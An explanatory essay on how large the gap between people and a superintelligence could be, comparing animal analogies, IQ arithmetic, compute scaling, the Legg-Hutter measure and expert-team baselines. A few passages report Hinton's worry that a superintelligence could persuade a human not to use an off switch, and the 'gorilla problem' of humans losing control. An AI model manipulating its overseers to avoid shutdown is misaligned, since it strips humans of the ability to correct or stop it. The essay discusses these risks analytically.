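Hawking argued that people evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Both examples show that something can surpass whatever produced it, but they are little evidence of how far, since Einstein's lead over his parents was far smaller than a person's lead over a snail. The rest of that gap would have to come from machines improving themselves, and in his answer Hawking doesn't estimate how far that process would go.

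Hawking's other comparison from the same session, quoted in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, illustrates harm without malice. He asks readers to imagine that they are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded. They don't hate ants, but "too bad for the ants". Such harm doesn't require a gap in intelligence, since dams have flooded the homes of many people who were just as intelligent as the engineers.

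Bostrom's comparison with a beetle or a worm is closer to Hawking's snail. Bostrom thought it described superintelligence better than the gap between a scientific genius and an average person. He also expects plenty of room above us because, he argues, humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, we filled that role because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible, but it doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go, since the first species to start a technological civilization is probably only just intelligent enough to do so.

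### Chimpanzees

The chimpanzee comparison is more modest, and Bostrom uses it as a minimum for what he calls quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* explains that such a machine could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but need not be better or faster at the things people can already do. Urban's skyscraper example also describes a missing ability rather than a slower or weaker one, because his chimp doesn't know that anyone builds skyscrapers.

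Apes also appear in arguments about power. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the question of whether people could stay in charge of more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem", because the survival of gorillas now depends largely on human decisions. This argument requires only an intelligence gap large enough for one species to control the other's habitat.

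The animal comparisons understate the claim in one respect. A superintelligence would, by definition, surpass people at virtually every mental task, but people don't surpass animals at all of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

### Hinton's children

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares people to young children. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems would be much smarter than people, and asked the audience to imagine working for a playground of three-year-olds. MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025) reprints the remark from Forbes, but the next sentence in that version has "them" getting around "you", which seems to swap the roles. Shibu (2025) reports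 the comparison more clearly, writing that AI could control people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to complete a task.

Hinton gave his latest version in a Toronto lecture in November 2026. He said a human supervising a much more intelligent system would be like a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, "except the difference in intelligence could be much greater" (reported by Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*). The child is two years older than before, but Hinton had not become more optimistic, so the child's age doesn't measure the gap in intelligence.

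Field was reminded of a parable by the historian Yuval Noah Harari in which people try to explain legal and financial systems to cows. This comparison is much bleaker than Hinton's. A three-year-old can't understand a mortgage either, but she may in 20 years, whereas a cow will never understand money, even though farmers buy and sell cows. People might catch up with what the machines know, given time and good teaching, if they are like the child, but not if they are like the cow or the snail.

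Understanding can also make the weaker side easier to control. In a television interview that 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) translated into Chinese, Hinton said he doesn't trust an emergency off switch because a person would have to be in charge of it, and a superintelligence would be far better than any human at talking that person out of using it. Persuasion of this kind works on children and adults, but not on snails, because it depends on understanding language.

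*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction that each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to persuade them. The assistant would block such attempts the way a filter blocks spam. In Hinton's playground, this would give every three-year-old an adult helper. That would make a big difference if the adults really were on the children's side, but Hinton thinks nobody knows how to ensure that.

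Hinton's more hopeful comparison is with a mother and her baby. He said in Las Vegas that they are the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants developers to aim for this relationship, even though a baby is further below an adult in intelligence than a three-year-old is. The baby has this control because the mother cares about it. He thinks current training instead produces a very clever machine fixated on getting rewards.

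"Controlled" is a strong word for the baby's influence over its mother, since the baby can get her out of bed at night but can't choose where the family lives. Hinton seems to accept this, since he said in the television interview that people won't be able to stay in charge and should try to create beings they would want to share the planet with.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that these systems are beings. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling them "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. If Marcus is right, it's hard to see how a machine could care about people as a mother does, although it might still act as if it did. His objection wouldn't affect the comparisons about comprehension, because a system doesn't have to feel anything to write a proof that nobody can follow.

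### The comparisons as numbers

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the intelligence explosion as an AI exceeding the potential of the human brain "by many orders of magnitude". Animal comparisons can seem to support such a claim, especially when they are based on neuron counts, as Son's goldfish comparison was.

Fortune (2023), in an article about Hinton's concerns, gives the human brain roughly 86 billion neurons. Estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion, and a pond snail has something like 20,000. A three-year-old has about as many as an adult. So:

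person ÷ chimpanzee = 86 billion ÷ 28 billion ≈ 3

person ÷ snail = 86 billion ÷ 20,000 ≈ 4.3 million

adult ÷ three-year-old ≈ 1

Measured by number of neurons, the gap in Hawking's comparison is about 1.4 million times as large as the gap in Urban's, and there is no gap between the adults and three-year-olds in Hinton's playground comparison. Young children have more connections between neurons than adults do, because the brain later prunes many of them, so the three-year-olds would rank above the adults by that measure.

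The chimpanzee comparison also fails by neuron count. If a superintelligence were to people as people are to chimpanzees, it would need three times as many neurons as a person, or about 260 billion, which is barely more than an elephant has. Bostrom's comparison with "a beetle or a worm" fails too, since the best-studied roundworm has 302 neurons, which would make a person about 285 million times as intelligent as the worm. Insects have far more neurons, but Bostrom treats the two animals as interchangeable. Son did much the same in his goldfish speech. Taylor reported that he also argued there that people who avoided AI would become apelike compared with those who used it, which by neuron count would shrink the gap from a factor of 10,000 to three.

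Tenfold steps may be a fairer measure than plain multiples, as they were for computing power. On that scale, a snail is about 6.6 steps from a person, and a chimpanzee is about half a step away. Yet nearly everything these writers have in mind when they talk about human intelligence, including science and skyscrapers, appeared in that half step.

The speakers therefore can't be referring to neuron counts. Hinton's remarks also suggest this. The Fortune article puts the brain at 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, so the brain had 100 to 200 times as many. Yet that same month, Hinton said developers were "very close" to machines more intelligent than people.

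Some other quantity might work better, but none of the speakers names one. Without such a quantity, the comparisons rank the machine above us and describe a relation, such as not understanding or not being in control, but they don't show how large the gap is. A reader can't tell whether Hawking expected a more capable machine than Hinton does, even though a snail is much further from a person than a five-year-old is.

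### Following a greater mind step by step

The animal comparisons may also misrepresent how a superintelligence would relate to people. An engineer can't make a chimpanzee understand a skyscraper by explaining it, but people often explain difficult things to each other. Millions of teenagers learn calculus, though hardly anyone could have invented it. People can also write an argument down and follow it line by line, without holding all of it in their heads. If a superintelligence wrote out its reasoning in small enough steps, people might eventually be able to follow all of it. The physicist David Deutsch defends a general version of this view. If it is right, no machine could ever surpass people in understanding as far as people surpass snails.

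This is a serious objection, because I. J. Good's machine could surpass every human and still be a good teacher. An example from mathematics gives it some support. Lichtenberg reports that in 2026 an AI proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's using an existing branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. People who knew that branch could presumably follow the proof.

But they hadn't found it, and being able to follow a result is different from being able to find it. It may also take too long to check. Suppose a proof has a billion steps and a mathematician can check one step a second for 2,000 hours a year:

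1,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 3,600 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 139 years

A thousand mathematicians could share the job and finish in under two months. Each would know that a thousandth of the proof was correct, but quite possibly none of them would understand why the theorem was true. A computer could check the steps much sooner, but that wouldn't give anyone the understanding either. Outside mathematics, there is often nothing for a computer to check. Someone could follow every line of a plan to reform a country's banks and miss the one important thing it left out.

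Step-by-step reading also requires the machine to write its steps in a language people know. Hinton said in the television interview that AI systems still do most of their reasoning in English, which researchers can read, but that he expects them to develop their own languages. He also said most professional mathematicians now believe that within ten years AI will develop branches of mathematics people can't understand. If that happened, it would be evidence against the objection, but good mathematicians would have to try and fail for years before anyone could tell that people were unable to understand the work and didn't just need more time.

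In the meantime, decisions would still be made. A girl who learns at 15 why her parents moved abroad when she was three may fully understand their reasons, but it is too late for her to influence the decision.

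## IQ scores in the thousands and whether intelligence has units

An IQ score puts a number on the gap between people and a superintelligence, unlike comparisons with snails and children. Several writers have used scores far above any human's. Son predicted a chip with an IQ of 10,000, and Bostrom imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) argued that combining existing genetic variants in one person could produce an ability corresponding to an IQ of 1,600. What such scores could mean depends on how psychologists calculate ordinary ones.

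### How an IQ score is made

"IQ" stands for intelligence quotient, because early testers divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old scored 150. Psychologists now give a test to a large sample of people, rank them, and convert each rank to a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100. On most tests the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points, so someone who does better than 84 percent of people is one standard deviation above average and gets 115.

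An IQ score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98 percent of people. It doesn't mean that the person got 30 percent more answers right or thinks 1.3 times as well. The standard deviation of 15 points is also a convention, and older versions of the Stanford-Binet test used 16.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
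| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |

If all eight billion people alive took a test hard enough to separate them, the top scorer would get about 195. Hsu, writing in Nautilus, put the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion, so perhaps one of them would have reached 200. No population has been large enough to define a higher score. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far fewer than the number of people needed for one of them to rank at 1,000.

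Real IQ tests cannot measure scores anywhere near the thousands. Psychologists have little good data on scores above about 145, and a perfect score shows only that the test was too easy for the person taking it.

The average performance that defines an IQ of 100 also changes over time. On some tests, raw scores rose by the equivalent of 30 IQ points over about a century, a change known as the Flynn effect, and test makers kept resetting the mean to 100. An average person today would score about 130 on those tests by the standards of a century ago. A prediction of an IQ of 1,000 is therefore ambiguous without a reference year.

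### Bostrom's 6,455

Bostrom brought up his hypothetical IQ score of 6,455 to dismiss it. If people somehow learned that a future AI would have that score, he wrote, they would have no idea what it could do. They wouldn't even know whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving typical test questions "but not much else". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, quotes the passage in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, its reply to Ernest Davis's review of *Superintelligence*.

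An IQ of 6,455 is absurd as a rank among people, because it is 424 standard deviations above average. Only one person in a number with about 39,000 zeros would score that high. But Bostrom's objection would apply equally to an AI that scored 125.

A short test can partly indicate a person's wider abilities because those abilities tend to go together. People with good memories for numbers are more likely than others to have large vocabularies and to be good at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Hsu reports that different reasonable versions of *g* correlate with each other at about 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nobody has shown that the same abilities go together in machines.

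TrackingAI gives IQ tests to AI models, including some questions that it keeps off the internet so that models can't have memorized the answers. AI scores on those questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. A person who scores 125 is in the top 5 percent. Few such people could have produced the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced that year, and hardly any would have made the mistakes those systems made about what is in a picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that such tests at best correlate with a wider set of abilities in one species.

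Bostrom thought a better test, designed for machines, might be useful to AI researchers, but that people still couldn't infer from a superhuman score what the machine could achieve in the world.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu's claim is about people, and unlike Son's it comes with a derivation. He estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount. Most people have a mixture of favorable and unfavorable ones. If the effects simply add up, chance differences in the mixture produce a bell curve, and one standard deviation corresponds to roughly the square root of the number of variants, which is 100. So someone with the favorable version of every variant would be far off the chart:

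10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 standard deviations above average

100 + (100 × 15) = an IQ of 1,600

In Nautilus, Hsu rounds this down to IQs "of order 1,000" and says it is not at all clear that scores that high mean anything. He is confident only that such a person would far surpass everyone who has ever lived.

The figure of 100 depends on leaving out how common each variant is, which Hsu says he does "for simplicity". Earlier in the paper, he gives an example that takes this into account. An average person in the example has the unfavorable version of 1,000 of the 10,000 variants, and someone three standard deviations above average has 900. Losing 100 unfavorable variants therefore raises IQ by three standard deviations, and losing all 1,000 raises it by 30. The resulting IQ is 550, about a third of 1,600.

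The estimate of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Hsu's group compared the DNA of several thousand people and looked for extra genetic differences between those whose abilities differed more. The signal was about 40 extra differences per standard deviation of ability. But the number of differences between any two people varies by about 1,500 for unrelated reasons, and even after averaging, this noise was somewhat larger than the signal. Because the result depends on the square root of the number of variants, a quarter as many variants would only halve it.

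Hsu's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the effects of different genes add up. He has good evidence for this among ordinary people. If each gene contributes a small amount independently, relatives should resemble each other in proportion to the genes they share, and they do. IQs correlate at 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and at 0.38 for full siblings raised apart, who share half as many genes.

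But ordinary people are within a few standard deviations of each other, and a curve can look straight over such a short range. Hsu uses examples from farming for larger differences. In an experiment that has run for over 100 generations, breeders selected some maize for high oil content and some for low, and the two strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with roughly one a month for wild chickens.

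The maize is strong evidence that additive effects can push a trait far beyond its natural range, although part of those 32 standard deviations lies below the starting point. The chickens show that additivity can fail, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg and breeders can't get much more than one a day, even if adding up the effects of variants predicts more. Nobody knows whether the human brain has a comparable limit or, if so, whether it comes at an IQ of 250 or 1,000.

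*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a hostile blog post, argues that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means, and Hsu himself comes close to admitting this. The post goes too far when it adds that nobody really knows what an IQ of 100 means, since 100 is the average score. The objection also doesn't undermine Hsu's more modest conclusion, because "smarter than anyone so far" requires only a ranking.

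He makes a smaller claim in the same paper, that some genetic combinations would be as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person. He puts von Neumann at about six standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 190, so another six would be an IQ of 280.

### Fifty points for each tenfold increase in computing

A 2026 internet forum post tried to give very high IQ scores a meaning that doesn't depend on ranking people. It starts from item response theory, a way of designing tests that places people and questions on one scale. A person's chance of answering a question correctly rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. On IQ tests, raising that chance from 10 to 90 percent takes about 50 points on average, with a range of about 25 to 70 or more.

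AI models' scores on benchmarks follow similar curves. Going from under 10 percent to over 90 percent usually takes 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude more effective training compute, and about one on average. If the two curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. The post presents this figure as a guess, with a range of 25 to 100.

On this scale, a 50-point gain raises the chance of solving a problem from 10 percent to 90 percent. That changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, so a 100-point gain multiplies the odds by 81 × 81, or 6,561. If a person with an IQ of 100 solves a certain problem half the time, a machine with an IQ of 200 would fail about once in 6,600 attempts.

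The differences between scores have a meaning here, and the ratios don't. The post describes ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, each of whom reliably beats the one before. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would be nine of these steps above an average person, which is not the same as being ten times as intelligent. In computing power:

(1,000 − 100) ÷ 50 = 18 tenfold increases

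The post forecasts that better chips will supply about five of these tenfold increases in effective compute before reaching physical limits, and better software perhaps another five. Most of the remaining eight would have to come from using vastly more energy. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues get about the same rate by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in software. At that pace, an IQ of 1,000 would take nearly two decades even without obstacles. Unless self-improving AI greatly speeds up this growth, the post puts the IQ of a superintelligence in the early 2030s at 300 to 500.

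Those results vary widely across the post's own range for the exchange rate. The table uses an IQ of 125 for today's AI, the figure on TrackingAI, to convert the forecast for the early 2030s.

| | 25 points per tenfold increase | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increases between IQ 100 and 1,000 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| IQ in the early 2030s | About 210 to 310 | 300 to 500 | 475 to 875 |
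| Compute equivalent to the human range (IQ 55 to 145) | 4,000 times | 63 times | 8 times |

If each tenfold increase adds 100 IQ points, reaching an IQ of 1,000 takes nine increases, fewer than the ten that the post forecasts from chips and software alone. At 25 points each, it takes 36, more than Forethought's limit of 33, which includes capturing all the energy of the Sun. Whether an IQ of 1,000 is physically possible therefore depends on a guess about how many points each increase adds. Bostrom's figure of 6,455 is out of reach at either rate, because even at 100 points each it would take about 64 tenfold increases.

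The bottom row is relevant to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hofstadter. At 50 points, people at the two ends of the human range differ as much as two AI models when one had 63 times the training compute of the other. The post describes this range as surprisingly wide. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so the post suggests that some brains learn more efficiently or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought.

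One reader objected that the shape of the AI curves comes from how the tests are designed. Nobody publishes a test that models can already pass, designers choose questions hard enough to challenge models for a while, and every score has to level off as it nears 100 percent, so, the reader argued, the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply was that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, which makes that the natural scale.

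The objection weakens the figure of 50 more than it weakens the choice of a logarithm. Scores take longer to rise from 10 to 90 percent on a test that mixes easy and very hard questions than on one whose questions are all alike. If designers had mixed their questions so that a typical test took two tenfold increases to pass instead of one, the same reasoning would have given 25 points. The comparison also uses whole tests for AI but single questions for people. As a better experiment, the post proposes giving the same unpublished questions to people and to models with different amounts of training, but it reports finding no one who had done this properly.

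TrackingAI's results are the closest to a direct measurement, and they show a gain of only 15 to 20 points a year, or about that much per tenfold increase. According to the post, this is too low because an AI with uneven abilities is slow to learn the last few kinds of question. That may be right, but the measurement is still below the bottom of the range, which gives some reason to doubt the range.

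Scores of 300 to 500 are far below Son's 10,000 but still very high on this scale, where a lead of 100 points already makes the outcome of most contests close to certain. However, the scale is based on data from IQ 70 to 145. To extend it to 900, someone would have to write questions that a machine with an IQ of 900 gets wrong half the time, and know the right answers.

### One ranking, several ratios

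Even if the exchange rate were exactly 50, IQ points still couldn't show how many times as intelligent one mind is as another. Other scales can produce such multiples, but they produce different ones.

Take a model trained with 10²⁵ effective operations and another, ten years later, trained with 10³⁵. This is the growth that Genewein and colleagues calculate if recent trends continue for a decade. Assume that more effective compute always makes a model smarter. One person scores the models by effective compute, and another counts the powers of ten:

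10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁵ = 10 billion

35 ÷ 25 = 1.4

Both scales rank the later model higher, and they would rank any models trained in between in the same order. But the later model is ten billion times as intelligent as the earlier one on one scale and 40 percent more intelligent on the other.

A third scale measures how well models predict text, which is what they are trained to do. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by a model's prediction error and finds that accuracy grows as the twentieth root of computing power. Doubling accuracy therefore takes about a million times as much computing power. By this measure, a ten-billionfold increase in computing power makes the later model 3.2 times as accurate.

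| Scale | Earlier model | Later model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10²⁵ | 10³⁵ | 10 billion |
| IQ at 50 points per tenfold increase | 125 | 625 | 5 |
| Accuracy in predicting text | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Powers of ten | 25 | 35 | 1.4 |

All four ratios are correct. The first is the right one for planning a training run, but none of them measures whether the later model could cure a disease or win an argument.

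Kurzweil's billionfold claim treats intelligence as proportional to computing power, but he has also described progress in levels of ability. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly reports asking him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so levels arrive at a steady pace. By that measure, a billionfold increase in computing might raise AI by a handful of levels.

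The Soviet physicist Lev Landau sorted theorists into classes, each with ten times the impact of the next. He put Einstein at 0.5 and eventually put himself at 2, which implies that Einstein had about 32 times his impact. Hsu, who describes the scale in Nautilus, thinks it could in principle continue past Einstein. The size of Einstein's lead depends on the factor Landau chose. If he had chosen two instead of ten, the physicists would have ranked in the same order, but Einstein would have had about 2.8 times Landau's impact.

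### The case against a single quantity

Kelly denies that minds can be ranked, as all four scales in the table require. He argues that intelligence is a collection of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His test is to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. Zoologists can measure many differences in how these animals think, but they have no single measure for ranking them. Kelly adds that nobody can say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expects comparing complex minds to be just as hard.

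Kelly's argument doesn't show that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a machine that beat people at every kind of thinking would be smarter however those kinds were weighted. Kelly predicts that no such machine will exist, since engineers always face trade-offs and a device that does everything does nothing especially well. He points out that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. The trade-off is less severe in software, because a general AI that needs to play chess or multiply large numbers can run a specialized program for it.

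Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this case more carefully. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. An image-recognition program may identify thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think this proves the program stupid, any more than an optical illusion proves that people are. But it does mean that passing or failing one test is weak evidence of an AI's other abilities.

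Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask what a single score would include. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take a great deal of processing, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count. Leaving vision out would exclude much of what human brains do. There is also no principled way to weigh the knowledge a system already has against its ability to work out something new. They expect future AI to be far ahead of people on a wide range of tasks and still behind on some, and they think this is more likely than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

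Recent AI gives this some support. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems still struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and that chatbots had trouble counting. The same year, Genewein and colleagues listed a proof about the equations of fluid flow among AI's results. Any person who could produce that proof could also count. But the two papers don't describe the same systems, and AI was improving quickly, so the contrast may overstate how uneven any one model is.

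When an AI and a person have different strengths, even their ranking can depend on how each ability is weighted. Suppose the AI scores 100 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and the person scores 50 and 80. If the two abilities count equally, the AI averages 70 and the person 65. If vision counts twice as much as mathematics, the AI averages 60 and the person 70.

MIRI thinks none of this hurts the argument that AI could leave people far behind, and points out that Bostrom himself calls the single dimension inessential. The philosopher David Chalmers has restated the intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence". In his version, systems good at programming create systems that are better at programming, and various other abilities improve as well. MIRI also imagines a Sumerian merchant who, soon after the invention of writing, predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster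 and faster. The merchant would have been broadly right, even though knowledge has no unit either and grew in several separate explosions.

That is a fair defense of "far smarter", but it doesn't support claims about how many times smarter, because if the merchant had predicted a 10,000-fold increase in knowledge, the prediction couldn't have been right or wrong.

*g* doesn't provide a unit of intelligence. It summarizes how abilities vary among people living at the same time, and Hsu quotes the psychologist James Flynn's view that the correlations behind it hold only in "a static social context". Over the twentieth century, some of the skills measured by IQ tests improved enormously while others barely changed. If one number can't describe how human abilities changed over a century of better schooling, there is little reason to expect it to cover machines.

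### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the scientists behind Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence, proposed the most serious candidate for a general unit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They deal with the weighting problem by including every task that a computer could generate. An agent interacts with each task and earns a reward between 0 and 1. Its score is the weighted sum:

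score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's average reward on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. A task with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

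Unlike IQ, this score has a true zero, which is no reward on any task, so "twice as intelligent" means something. The score can't exceed 1, because no reward exceeds 1 and the programs are coded so that their weights sum to at most 1. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealized learner that Hutter had described earlier. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues treat this kind of ideal agent as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

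A finite maximum puts a cap on every multiple:

largest possible multiple of a person = AIXI's score ÷ the person's score

If a person scores 0.1, nothing can be more than ten times as intelligent. For Son's 10,000 to be possible, a person would have to score less than 0.0001, and for a billion, less than a billionth. Scoring that low is harder than it seems. Someone who earned the full reward on one task whose program is 10 bits long would score at least 1/1,024, which caps the multiple at 1,024. Even an agent that acts at random earns something, because some tasks reward almost any action.

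The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes 10 bits in one programming language might take 30 in another, which would raise the cap for that person from about a thousand to about a billion. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify a language, so some of the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about comes back.

The score also can't be calculated exactly. Finding *K* for a task means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that could ideally serve as a practical test. Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) called the score "only asymptotically computable" and offered an approximation. A longer calculation gets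 closer to the true value, but there is no way to tell how close. So nobody knows what a person would score, and the cap, which depends on that number, is also unknown.

A low cap wouldn't prove that superintelligence will be only slightly better than people, either. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the total weight of tasks above a given complexity shrinks toward zero as that complexity rises. Two agents might score 0.98 and 0.99 even though only one of them could run a research laboratory.

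*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a critique by economists, supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. For example, a realistic simulation of a human body would need a very long program, so learning to cure cancer in it would add almost nothing to a machine's score. The machine could gain more by getting slightly better at a simple guessing game.

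## Gaps measured against groups of human experts

Because nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score, some writers describe the gap as an amount of human work, which can be counted in experts and years. They say how many experts a machine would have to beat, how long those experts would have, or how much sooner the machine would finish. Such claims are easier to check than a multiple of intelligence, but they mostly measure output, which a machine can increase without becoming smarter.

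### Google DeepMind's definition

The most detailed claim of this kind is in *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind's report of June 2026. Genewein and colleagues use "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. This rules out AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go. As a minimum, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For a team of 20,000:

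20,000 experts × 10 years = 200,000 person-years

The machine would have to beat the result of all that work in one year. The work equals what 5,000 people do over 40-year careers. Genewein and colleagues compare the team to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation.

For many tasks, 200,000 person-years is far more than people could use. Twenty thousand novelists wouldn't write a better novel together than the best of them would alone. The definition allows for this by letting the human side use either its best individual or a group of the ideal size. For a novel, the machine might have to beat only ten years of one novelist's work. So the 200,000 figure isn't a multiple of human intelligence, and it doesn't apply to every task.

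Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 because better technology makes people more capable, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues assume that a team starting with 2010 technology couldn't do that in ten years.

A drawback of the fixed date is that a machine could beat the 2010 team and still lose to a team of the same size today, because experts now have AI tools that nobody had in 2010. Nobody can hold the contest exactly as described, either, because experts can't forget what they have learned since then. A rough substitute would be to give a machine only what a field knew in 2010 and see whether it got further in a year than the field had by 2020. That would be easier for the machine than the original contest, since real researchers don't all work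 on one problem or coordinate well.

The tenfold speed requirement also conflicts with a limit that the report itself lists, which is that slow experiments hold back fast minds. If a drug's side effects appear only after ten years, no machine can finish the trial in one year. The definition covers "virtually all" tasks, which allows some exceptions, but medicine alone would have many.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", which counts a system as superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with help from a large group of people. A pocket calculator already meets that standard for long multiplication. The definition needs no fixed date because the helpers can use any technology, including other AI, which could make it much harder to meet. They say the definition could also be misunderstood, because people would still have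 a part in getting the machine to produce things they find worthwhile, even if they could no longer improve its thinking. Genewein and colleagues kept the 2010 version.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

According to the report, digital minds have six advantages over biological ones, and each should grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in and produce information faster, and language models already read several books in seconds. They can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they can memorize much of the internet.

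The remaining advantages come from being software. An AI can move to a better computer, possibly even while it is running. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restart the copies as needed. The copies can also directly share what they learn, whereas a person has to put it into words for someone else to study. A company with one expert AI needs only more chips to get another, instead of having to find or train a human expert.

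The list gives reasons to expect a large gap but no estimate of its size. The only large figure near it is for how many copies of an AI could run. If recent trends continued for a decade, effective compute would grow 10 billion times, enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth for every copy that can run today. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They add that more advanced AIs might need much more compute per copy, which would reduce the number of copies.

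AI's advantage in communication speed could turn out to be a handicap. The report cites an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas about the world partly because they communicate slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to work out what matters, but a machine that can send everything may never need to, and might not develop the ability. Genewein and colleagues think training on human writing has already given AI some of these ideas, but they don't know whether that is enough.

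### All of humanity and a country of geniuses

In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses "strong superintelligence" to mean a machine with far more intellectual power than all of humanity combined. Humanity has about 400,000 times as many people as a team of 20,000, but it is a harder baseline to use because it has never worked together on one problem, and it is as ambiguous as Musk's "all humans combined".

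*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, reserves full AGI for systems that match the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts, and defines superintelligence as anything beyond that. The essay argues against building either. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI requires only the ability of a median person, so two people who agree that "superintelligence will follow soon after AGI" may be predicting very different increases in ability.

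Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives both a number of copies and a speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". As Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes it, the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or together. For just one million of them:

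1,000,000 copies × 10 to 100 = 10 million to 100 million person-years of thinking a year

That is 50 to 500 times the 200,000 person-years in the DeepMind example. Amodei notes that slow responses from the physical world, or from the software a copy is using, may keep the copy from working at full speed.

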